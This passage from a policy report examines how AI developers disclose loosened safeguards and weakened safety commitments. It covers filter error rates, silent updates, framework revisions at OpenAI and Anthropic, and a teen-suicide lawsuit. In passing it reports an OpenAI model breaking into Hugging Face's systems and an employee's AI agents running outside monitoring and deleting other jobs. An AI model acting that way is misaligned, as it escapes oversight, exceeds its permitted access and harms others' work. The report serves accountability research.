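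OpenAI comes closer to publishing both errors with its biology refusal scores for GPT-6 Astra, although these leave out the classifiers.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026) covers a more specialised model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the Rosalind series supports research in biology, drug discovery and medicine, and only trusted organisations had access to version 5.5. The addendum lists eight tests of the newer model's biological and chemical abilities, including one on troubleshooting virology experiments. It also has sections on trust-based access, on the model's behaviour and system safeguards, and on biological and chemical safeguards.

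To judge the safeguards on a model like Rosalind, an outsider needs more than the filter's error rates. Vetted scientists are supposed to get answers that the public cannot, so much of the protection comes from deciding whom to admit. An organisation that passes the checks but should not have is the equivalent of a false negative. Useful figures would include how many organisations applied, how many the developer turned down and how many later lost access.

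### What reporting standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is the best-developed checklist for reports of this kind, though it covers tests of whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological abilities rather than loosened safeguards. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with worked examples of good reporting. McCaslin and colleagues proposed it because developers' reports often lacked the information that third parties would need to vouch for the quality of a test.

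*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. It notes that several developers already share many details with selected bodies such as national AI safety institutes, and argues that fuller public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

A developer could meet all 28 of STREAM's criteria and still publish nothing about its filter, because STREAM covers what a model can do, not how often a safeguard stops it. Both matter when a safeguard is loosened, and in August Anthropic disclosed something about Fable 5's capabilities but no catch rate. Each missed request matters more when the model is more capable, so an outsider needs to know the catch rate more precisely.

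AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan for testing safeguards rigorously. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. This format would suit a loosening well. If a developer's argument for releasing a model relied on a filter with a certain catch rate, the developer would have to return to that step after changing the filter and show that the conclusion still holds.

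### What a sufficient notice would contain

No existing standard sets out what a developer should publish when it loosens a safeguard in a running model, but most of the contents follow from the problems above. Where an exact figure might help attackers, the developer could publish a range and give the exact value to an outside checker. A sufficient notice would include:

- the date of the change, and the models, products and groups of users it affects;
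- the old and new rules, or enough worked examples to show which requests the model will newly answer;
- the catch rate and false-positive rate of the old and new filters on the same test requests, scored under both sets of rules, with the launch version included if there have been several changes;
- the number and origin of the test requests, the margin of error, and separate results for severe-risk, dual-use and harmless requests;
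- the results of adversarial tests on the complete system, including any fallback model, with the time and number of attempts the testers had;
- the names of any outside reviewers, and whether they examined the finished filter or only the plan for it;
- the date of the next measurement, and the result that would lead the developer to tighten the safeguard again.

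## Do developers tell the public when a running system changes?

Developers usually announce new models, but they announce changes to models already in use much less consistently. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers. Eight keep public release notes, but only two flag safety-relevant changes in them.

Abraham and Bucknall count an undisclosed change as a silent update if it materially affects how the system behaves towards users, even if the model itself stays the same. This includes changes to a safety classifier or to the rules that decide which model receives a request. For scoring, they also expected a disclosure to tie the change to a named version and a date. Anthropic announced the Fable 5 change in August, so it was plainly not silent in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether the announcement meets the stricter standard, because the model kept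 its name while the filter around it changed.

### Nine developers and seven hosts

Abraham and Bucknall studied nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also studied seven hosting services, such as AWS Bedrock and Azure OpenAI, which sell access to other companies' models. They asked 29 questions about each developer, including whether it lets customers keep using a specific version and whether it names the version tested when it publishes safety tests. Four more questions applied only to the hosts.

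A single rater answered the questions using public documents, ordinary customer access, and archived web pages from up to a year earlier, and linked the scores to more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author checked whether the evidence justified the scores but did not score the companies independently, so the study does not measure how often two raters would disagree. Where every company scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

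Developers scored an average of 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23, followed by Cohere with 22, Anthropic with 20 and Google with 18. Meta scored lowest with 8, though its programming interface was only partly open during the study. The totals include points for things like how much warning customers get before a company retires a model, so a high score does not mean that a company would announce a weaker filter, and the answers to individual questions are more informative.

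| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Keeps public release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Compares safety between versions | 6 of 9 |
| Describes behaviour changes in existing models | 3 or 4 of 9 (the paper gives both figures) |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in release notes | 2 of 9 |
| States which exact version runs its chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| Lets an outsider match a served model to its published evaluation | 0 of 9 |

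Developers test their models and publish a good deal about the results, but they are far less likely to tell the public when those results are out of date.

The study cannot show how many silent updates took place, because the quality of a developer's release notes does not show whether any changes were left out. Retesting can provide some of the missing evidence, as it did when SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 was refusing fewer risky biology prompts than before.

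But retesting can put outsiders in breach of contract. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere does so explicitly, while the other five prohibit some competitive uses in language broad enough to cover benchmarking. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. A university researcher is in a different position from a rival company, but has to rely on the developer to treat the two differently.

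The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers regularly score AI companies, provides similar evidence. Abraham and Bucknall note that its 2025 edition identified disclosure after release as one of the weakest areas. The average total score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although new questions and newly included companies may explain part of the fall. The Index is weaker evidence about safeguards than the *Silent Updates* study because many of its questions about the period after release concern how people use a model and what effects it has.

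### Why a model's name is not enough

An outsider cannot tell from OpenAI's system card whether the safety results for GPT-5 apply to the model that answers her questions. The card lists scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but OpenAI's programming interface offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card does not identify which dated version produced the scores.

Anthropic came closest to solving this problem. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 stated that the evaluations used the final released version, which customers can request by name. But some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Outsiders must also trust Anthropic that the model served under that name is the one it tested, with the same classifiers and instructions.

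A model's name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" referred to a succession of models across ten documented releases in nineteen months. A name can also refer to two models at once. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in August 2026, Codex, the company's programming tool, kept the July version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) documents the difference and labels the versions by month. Without those labels, a researcher could easily test one version and draw conclusions about the other.

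Replicate, a hosting service, identifies each deployed model by a content hash, a string of characters computed from the model's files. Any change to the files produces a different string, so an evaluator can record the hash and later check whether the model has changed.

A hash of the model alone would not change if a filter were loosened. Anthropic could replace Fable 5's biology classifier without changing the model's weights. A developer would have to include the classifier and its settings in the hash and give someone outside the company a way to check it. Each host would also need its own record, because hosts can apply different filters. Azure OpenAI, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own interface does not.

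### Three triggers for disclosure

Regulators use phrases such as "substantial modification" to decide when a developer has to report or retest. Abraham and Bucknall argue that these phrases rarely come with clear thresholds and propose three triggers instead.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in ability or in refusals on a fixed set of safety questions, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again in full |
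| Behaviour | Answers to a large set of prompts drift past a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a classifier, system prompt, routing rule, tool or similar part | Record the change publicly within a fixed period |

Anthropic's August rewrite of the biology classifier would have set off the component trigger. The rule would apply whether the new filter was looser, stricter or better, so the developer would not get to decide whether the change mattered. But the rule requires very little information. A log entry reading "biology classifier updated, 7 August" might satisfy it, and the public would learn much less from that entry than from Anthropic's announcement.

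The behaviour trigger might have missed the change. A set of 10,000 prompts on all subjects might include 100 about elementary biology. If the old filter stopped 90 of those and the new one stopped 85% fewer, about 76 answers would differ, less than 1% of the set. Biology students would notice immediately, but the change could easily fall below a threshold designed for the whole system. Separate thresholds for sensitive subjects would fix this.

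Whether the capability trigger goes off depends on which safety questions the developer uses. If they are all harmful requests, it goes off only when the filter starts blocking noticeably more or fewer of them, which is the change outsiders most need to know about. If the set also contains harmless questions, a large cut in false positives could require a full evaluation even though protection had not changed. The test would also have to count a fallback as a refusal, or it could miss most of what Fable 5's filter does.

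A developer would normally run these tests itself. If it reported that a change fell below the threshold, outsiders would still need to know how many harmful requests it had used in the tests. The component trigger helps by giving outsiders the date to retest. Abraham and Bucknall also propose legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith, since a public log is of limited use to someone whose contract prohibits testing.

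Their thresholds are only illustrations. They acknowledge that developers could tune a system to pass known tests while its behaviour changed elsewhere. Rotating the questions or keeping some secret would make this harder. A log of every component could become so long that readers would miss important changes among routine ones, unless developers marked the entries that affect severe risks.

OpenAI already keeps a dated list of revisions to the GPT-6 Astra system card. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix. A week later, it added an appendix about Dots, always-on agents built on Astra. A similar list for safeguards would let readers see when a classifier changed and which published results came from the old version.

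### ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would loosen ChatGPT's restrictions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health. He said it had since mitigated the serious risks and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". He promised a version with a more expressive personality within weeks, and erotica for verified adults in December. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on product safety, publicly asked the company to prove that it had dealt with the risks.

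On 27 October, OpenAI published estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Adler objected that the company had not compared these rates with those of earlier months, so readers could not tell whether the problem was getting smaller.

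OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares ChatGPT's default model as of 15 August with the updated version launched on 3 October. OpenAI created new tests for mental health and for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and used language models to grade the answers against its policies. OpenAI reported that the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92% in difficult mental-health conversations and from 50% to 97% in conversations about emotional dependence.

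These large improvements support the claim that OpenAI had made the model safer. But they do not show that relaxing the restrictions would be safe, because both versions compared came before the announcement. To test the loosening, OpenAI would have had to run the same questions on the relaxed version and publish a third set of scores. The tests were also new, so outside researchers had not yet had a chance to find their weaknesses.

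OpenAI carried out only part of the plan. In November 2025 it released GPT-5.1, a warmer default model with a choice of personalities. It missed the December date for erotica and shelved the feature indefinitely in March 2026, according to press reports. Outsiders can check whether ChatGPT writes erotica for adults, but Altman never listed the other restrictions, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI has relaxed those "in most cases".

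The early announcement was still useful because it let Adler ask for evidence before the most contested change took effect. Critics would have had something more definite to examine if OpenAI had also named the restrictions and committed to testing the relaxed version.

### GPT-6 and users under 18

A developer can also report a loss of protection in the document that accompanies the new version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for the 7 October update, recorded worse scores on tests for users under 18. The previous month, OpenAI's *Safety Overview* had described GPT-6 Astra as applying age-appropriate boundaries more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two statements are compatible because they concern different models, but a parent who had read only about Astra could have been misled about the other GPT-6 models.

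A drop like this counts as a loosening if the model now declines fewer of the requests it should decline, even if nobody intended it. Training a model to be more helpful in one area can easily alter its behaviour in another, so a developer that announces only its deliberate changes would miss some that matter. The main way to catch unintended changes is to run the same safety tests on every version and publish the results that got worse along with those that improved.

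A worse score in October does not establish that a teenager using ChatGPT was less protected. In the August card for GPT-5.6, the baseline for the October comparison, OpenAI explained that it builds its tests around difficult cases that existing models were not yet handling well. Error rates on such tests are much higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI also runs the tests without system-level safeguards, the protections that surround the model in the finished product, and these may have made up the difference.

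The other layers may also have faults. In August OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a mode with extra protections that include alerting parents when a child may be in serious danger. Fowler (2026) described tests of the finished product by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. One tester, posing as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent, spent 15 minutes writing about harming herself without triggering an alert. Longer conversations, some lasting an hour, didn't trigger one either.

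Fowler published these results on the same day as OpenAI's system card, so the tests are evidence about ChatGPT for Teens in general, not the October update. But they show how much a model's score can leave out. A model that answered every message about self-harm appropriately would get a perfect score on OpenAI's refusal tests even if the alert to parents never went off.

A developer that discloses a loosened safeguard at release can measure the version people will actually use, which is a clear advantage over Altman's advance promise. But users get the warning and the new model together. If the developer also explains why it accepted the lower score and which other safeguards it expects to compensate, outsiders can at least test that explanation. Changes made between system cards are less likely to be disclosed this way. Developers have no comparable routine for publishing results when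 they adjust a classifier without releasing a model.

### Eleven months without biology classifiers

The third case became public only after it was over. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that the company's biological-weapons classifiers had not been running on one large body of traffic, which came from contractors hired by outside vendors to talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers for use in training. Anthropic published the report on 14 August, a week after announcing its looser biology filter for Fable 5.

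The gap began in May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these classifiers, and lasted until April 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that roughly 50,000 people had access during that time and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. It was up to the vendors to vet them, and Anthropic conceded that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it plans for.

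The classifiers apparently never covered this traffic, so the episode was strictly a gap in the safeguards rather than a loosening of them. The difference is small for an outsider, because Anthropic had published safety assessments that relied on its classifiers, and those assessments were wrong about a group of users the size of a small city.

The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. Traffic from the contractor platforms was sent with this setting on, which stopped the classifiers from blocking anything. It also turned off the record of what they would have blocked, so no suspicious conversation reached a reviewer. Staff looking at the records would have seen no flagged requests, just as if nobody had asked a dangerous question. Regularly sending a known harmful request through every channel would have exposed the fault, because the request would not have been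 blocked.

Anthropic then had to search the old conversations. It used one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message a person had sent during the period for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers so that the developer can fix the problem. Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in the remaining 62, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

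This is reassuring, but the final number may be small partly because Sonnet 5 missed dangerous conversations, especially ones disguised as ordinary research. Anthropic could help estimate how many it missed by counting how many of the deliberately harmful red-team transcripts Sonnet 5 caught.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. An attacker in that role would have had a ready excuse for asking about weapons, so setting the red-team conversations aside excludes the ones where a careful attacker would have been hardest to spot. Reviewers would need to compare those conversations with each person's assigned work.

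Anthropic also argued that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi partly disagreed, arguing that an attacker might be stuck on one step and need only a single good answer. Anthropic's argument is also weaker for contractors than for most users, because many contractors' jobs involved talking to the models at length.

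Anthropic published its previous Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, and rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low. In August it revised that February rating to low. Abraham and Bucknall worry that outsiders cannot match a published assessment to the system in use. In this case Anthropic could not do so either, because its staff believed a safeguard was running when it was not.

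The main remaining concern is that there may be other gaps like this one, which thezvi noted was also Anthropic's main worry. The report gives some reason to think there could be. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. In another incident, an employee's AI agents ran outside the company's monitoring on a cluster with very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic discovered them only because one deleted many other jobs.

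Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this. The blogger thezvi observed that the company had revealed a lot it did not have to, and thought moderately better of it as a result, assuming it was not withholding something worse. Nobody outside the company had confirmed that assumption by reviewing the report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request an external review but had not done so.

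None of the three proposed triggers would have revealed the gap while it lasted, because a company cannot report a fault it does not know about. A fixed reporting period could still have shortened the delay between April, when Anthropic closed the gap, and mid-August, when it told the public. In between, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and then loosened the model's biology safeguards, and both times it asked people to rely on classifiers of the kind that had failed to run for eleven months.

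## How openly have developers relaxed their written safety policies?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish new versions of their safety frameworks, usually with a list of changes. Even so, outsiders have found weakened commitments that the lists left out or made hard to notice. How much a weakened commitment matters depends on whether the next model could have met the old rule.

### OpenAI's 2025 revision

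OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. In a progress update for the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would revise the framework, including its risk thresholds, later that year. Readers could not tell from the announcement whether the rules would become stricter or looser.

OpenAI published the new version on 15 April 2025. The next day it released o3 and o4-mini, the first models it had assessed under the new rules, so outsiders had one day to compare the two versions before OpenAI relied on the new one for a release.

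OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and explained that more capable models would need better safeguards and faster testing. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch, which follows the safety practices of AI companies, called the new version clearly better overall but objected that OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work, which left the framework without much of a commitment.

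OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a change log with twelve entries, several of which openly describe weaker commitments. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a category that it studies but does not measure at every major release. It also shifted priority from safety drills to continuous attempts to break its safeguards.

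OpenAI had announced and explained the change on persuasion, so people could argue about it. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the decision a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An unnamed safety researcher at another organisation thought it reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release.

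### The missing entry

Steven Adler, who later challenged OpenAI over ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions, noticed that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which can give it specialist skills or make it refuse fewer requests, so testing a fine-tuned version helps a developer estimate what a determined attacker could get the model to do.

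The 2025 text mentions fine-tuning as something testers might do "if the weights will be released", that is, if anyone will be able to download and retrain the model. A footnote adds that a model fine-tuned from one below the framework's High threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to think it has become much more capable. None of the twelve entries in the change log mentions a dropped requirement. The closest one refers to "more detail" on how OpenAI brings out a model's full abilities during testing.

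OpenAI still tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, which covers attackers who use fine-tuning to remove refusals. It also lists letting customers fine-tune a model as a change that can require a new assessment. It has mainly stopped covering cases where extra training adds specialist knowledge that the original model lacked.

Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework. OpenAI may have considered the change minor, since the log covers only what it calls key changes. But anyone who relied on the log would have believed the old requirement still stood, and Adler could spot the omission only because he knew the earlier version.

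### The rival-release clause

The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to require weaker safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its requirements in that area only if it:

- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
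- publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm when an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival's model gives anyone instructions for a known pathogen, OpenAI's refusal only sends the attacker to the rival. This assumes the two models are about equally capable and easy to use. If OpenAI's model is better at laboratory troubleshooting, its refusals still protect people.

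If the rival's safeguards stop 50% of harmful requests and OpenAI's stop 95%, OpenAI could drop to 55% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the requirement not to increase overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement. If every developer adopted the same clause, the others could lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful one. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, responded to the revision by warning that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

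Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause in OpenAI's policy lets the company adjust its safeguards but not abandon them, so it is narrower than their report suggests.

The duty to acknowledge an adjustment publicly is valuable because it rules out silent loosening on these grounds. But the framework sets no deadline for the acknowledgement and does not require OpenAI to name the safeguard or give its old and new strength. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that it would "first" confirm the change in risk and acknowledge the adjustment, which implies that the public would be told before any safeguard was loosened, but the framework's wording leaves the order unclear.

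Rivals' releases can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, one factor it considers is the existing risk from other companies' models. A dangerous release elsewhere could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without any formal adjustment, so the duty to tell the public might never apply.

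### The framework meets Astra

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical threshold, the highest level of danger. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said it would "evolve" its safety framework to cover safeguards throughout training. It cited the evidence about Astra and an incident in which another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the change as a rewrite of a document that mostly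 dated from 2023.

OpenAI said its planned rewrite would tighten the policy, and its actions in August support that description. It had paused some training for two weeks, moved risky work into more isolated systems and extended its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Some Astra training continued under the stricter controls.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release under the existing framework. The model reached that level before the update that OpenAI had expected, but not promised, to make. OpenAI may well have met the halting rule by pausing work and setting out new protections. But outsiders cannot check this against the framework, because it details safeguards only for the lower, High threshold.

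OpenAI based its case for releasing Astra on its own safeguards and did not invoke the rival-release clause. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported on 28 September that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, explains how the company protects models from training through release. Such an account is useful, but the company can change a practice more easily than a rule it has promised to follow.

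Accounts also conflicted over who was looking after the framework. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained.

### A second OpenAI framework

OpenAI has made a firmer promise about changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document it introduced on 28 May to show how it complies with California and EU law (OpenAI, 2026). The company commits to publishing material changes to that framework, with justifications, within 30 days of making them, much as California law requires. The change log for the Preparedness Framework contains no such commitment.

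The two documents overlap. For instance, their thresholds for biological capabilities are almost identical, so OpenAI would probably have to explain a change to that threshold. But the rival-release clause appears only in the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could rewrite it without triggering the promise. The newer document brings back persuasion under the name "harmful manipulation". OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

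### Anthropic before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. Anthropic first applied level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Critics quickly raised two complaints about the policy.

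In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". On the day of the release, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, argued that the company had abandoned this promise. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show when a model is nearing a threshold, and that these were still missing.

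Both sides were partly right. Anthropic had dropped its 2023 promise, and the promised tests did not exist. But it had made the change well before the release and recorded it in a redline, a copy of the policy with additions and deletions marked. Obsolete corrected its article to include this. A reader who looked only at the summary on Anthropic's website would still have missed the change, because the summary did not mention it.

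The other complaint was that a change, though easy to find, came very late. On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic relaxed the security required at level 3. The protections no longer had to stop employees who already had access to "systems that process model weights" from stealing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic considered the change minor and argued that stolen weights contribute little to the danger from amateur weapon-makers.

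Critics doubted this, since people might steal a powerful model for other reasons and then spread it widely. Hackers also often break in through an employee's account, so weaker protection against insiders can help outsiders too. The marked-up text showed exactly what the new exemption said, but not how many employees it covered or why Anthropic needed it that week. Some critics suspected that the company could not meet the old standard. It may have met the standard with temporary measures, but nobody outside the company could tell.

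Late changes are defensible because a company learns most about a model's risks shortly before release, and may honestly conclude then that a rule was stricter than necessary. But a late change leaves outsiders no time to object before the company relies on it. Even a short public comment period would have let critics ask how many employees the exemption covered while the answer could still affect the release.

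When Obsolete asked what a commitment was worth if Anthropic could withdraw it without public scrutiny, the spokesperson pointed to the company's process for making changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This process makes careless changes less likely, but it does not give the public the reasons for the changes the board approves.

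### Replacing the pledge to pause

Anthropic announced its most important loosening more openly than any other. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

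On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this pledge with a conditional one. Under the revised policy, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*, the company will delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic therefore no longer promises to stop if it believes its rivals are level with it or ahead.

Semafor summarised the company's reasoning. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". On this view, if a careful company stops while its competitors continue, they will still build dangerous models, and the careful company will lose influence over how the industry does so.

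How strong this argument is depends on what effect a pause would have on others. If the other companies would ignore it, the pause would only avoid the risk Anthropic itself would have added. If it would alarm governments or shame competitors into slowing down, the old pledge was worth much more. Tegmark told Axios that AI companies had created the race themselves by resisting regulation for years, and that turning their voluntary commitments into law might have prevented it. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that one company pausing alone in 2026 would have helped.

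Anthropic's new condition is also hard to check because it depends on what the company believes about its own lead, and the company knows far more than the public about its unreleased models. OpenAI's clause depends on a rival's release, which outsiders can often observe.

Anthropic (2026) said when announcing the new version that it was adding measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Version 3.0 of the policy (2026) introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. It also sets rules for how Anthropic chooses external reviewers, what access they get and what a review should contain. These duties require Anthropic to explain its risks, but a company can explain a risk fully and still go ahead. The August 2026 Risk Report shows the benefit of these duties, because it disclosed a serious gap in the company's classifiers, and their limit, because no outsider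 had reviewed it.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Open publication does not answer that complaint, because people who had trusted Anthropic for its pledge to pause learned of the change promptly but could not undo choices they had already made.

Less than four months later, Anthropic launched Fable 5. The company has not shown whether Fable 5 would have passed under the old pledge, so outsiders do not know whether the change affected that release.

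### Raine v. OpenAI

Developers also write rules for how their models should behave in conversation. OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. When it dropped persuasion from the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework, it put part of its policy on persuasion in the Model Spec.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. In an amended complaint filed in October, they alleged that OpenAI had twice weakened its written rules on self-harm. According to the complaint, earlier guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. The Model Spec of May 2024, published days before GPT-4o's release, required it to continue the conversation and offer support and crisis resources. They also alleged that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide from its list of prohibited content and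 instead instructed the model to take care in risky situations.

The family also alleged that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to about 300 a day in April, and that the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. The timing fits their claim but does not prove it, because a boy whose condition was worsening might have written more under either set of rules. The 2024 change also has a plausible justification, since abruptly ending a conversation can further isolate a person in distress. Whether it made ChatGPT safer depends on how well the model handled the conversations it no longer refused, and readers cannot learn that from the rule's wording.

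In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had violated its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it. At the end of 2025, the case was expected to go to a jury, and no court had ruled on whether the changed rules contributed to his death.

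A lawsuit can reveal evidence that a developer would not otherwise publish. Both versions of the Model Spec are public, but the family's lawyers can also ask a court to order OpenAI to hand over internal messages and test results. Those records could show why the company changed the rules and whether it measured the effect on people at risk.

### What change logs and marked-up texts show

A change log is a summary, so its author decides which changes to include. A redline shows every edit, including those the author considers unimportant or would prefer readers to overlook. If OpenAI had published a redline in April 2025, readers could have seen that the old rule on fine-tuning was gone even if they didn't remember it.

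| Weakened commitment | Date of change | Related release | How outsiders could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tests of fine-tuned models | 15 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini, one day later | By comparing the two versions |
| Anthropic: define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 | October 2024, by Anthropic's account | Claude Opus 4, seven months later | In the redline, but not plainly in the summary |
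| Anthropic: security against insiders | 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, eight days later | In the published list and redline |
| Anthropic: pledge to pause | 24 February 2026 | Fable 5, less than four months later | In the published policy and press reports |

Redlines work best for small edits. When a company reorganises a whole policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026, the redline marks nearly everything and readers again need a summary. When a company revises a policy often, readers can see how far a commitment has moved only by comparing the latest version with the first, as with successive changes to a filter. Anthropic keeps a page with its current and earlier versions and their redlines, and by 8 July 2026 it had reached version 3.4, less than five months after version 3.0.

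Neither format requires a company to give its reasons. OpenAI explained why it stopped tracking persuasion, and Anthropic explained why it relaxed its protection against insiders, but critics still did not know why Anthropic had to make that change eight days before a release. The date on a policy shows when a change took effect, but not when staff first proposed it or whether they already knew that the next model would fail the old test.

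It is even harder to find out how a policy change affects models already in use. A company may have told customers or regulators that a model was safe because it met a particular rule, but a redline of that rule does not show which models' safety claims relied on it. Many loosened safeguards never appear in a framework's history. Even a complete set of redlines of the Responsible Scaling Policy would not show how Anthropic rewrote its unpublished rules for Fable 5's biology classifier.

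## What does the law require developers to publish?

California and the European Union both require the largest AI developers to explain how they manage severe risks. In both places, the main duties arise when a company changes its safety framework or releases a new model. Loosening a filter on a model already in use may involve neither. Anthropic announced its August change to Fable 5's biology classifier, but the law probably did not require it to.

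### California's SB 53

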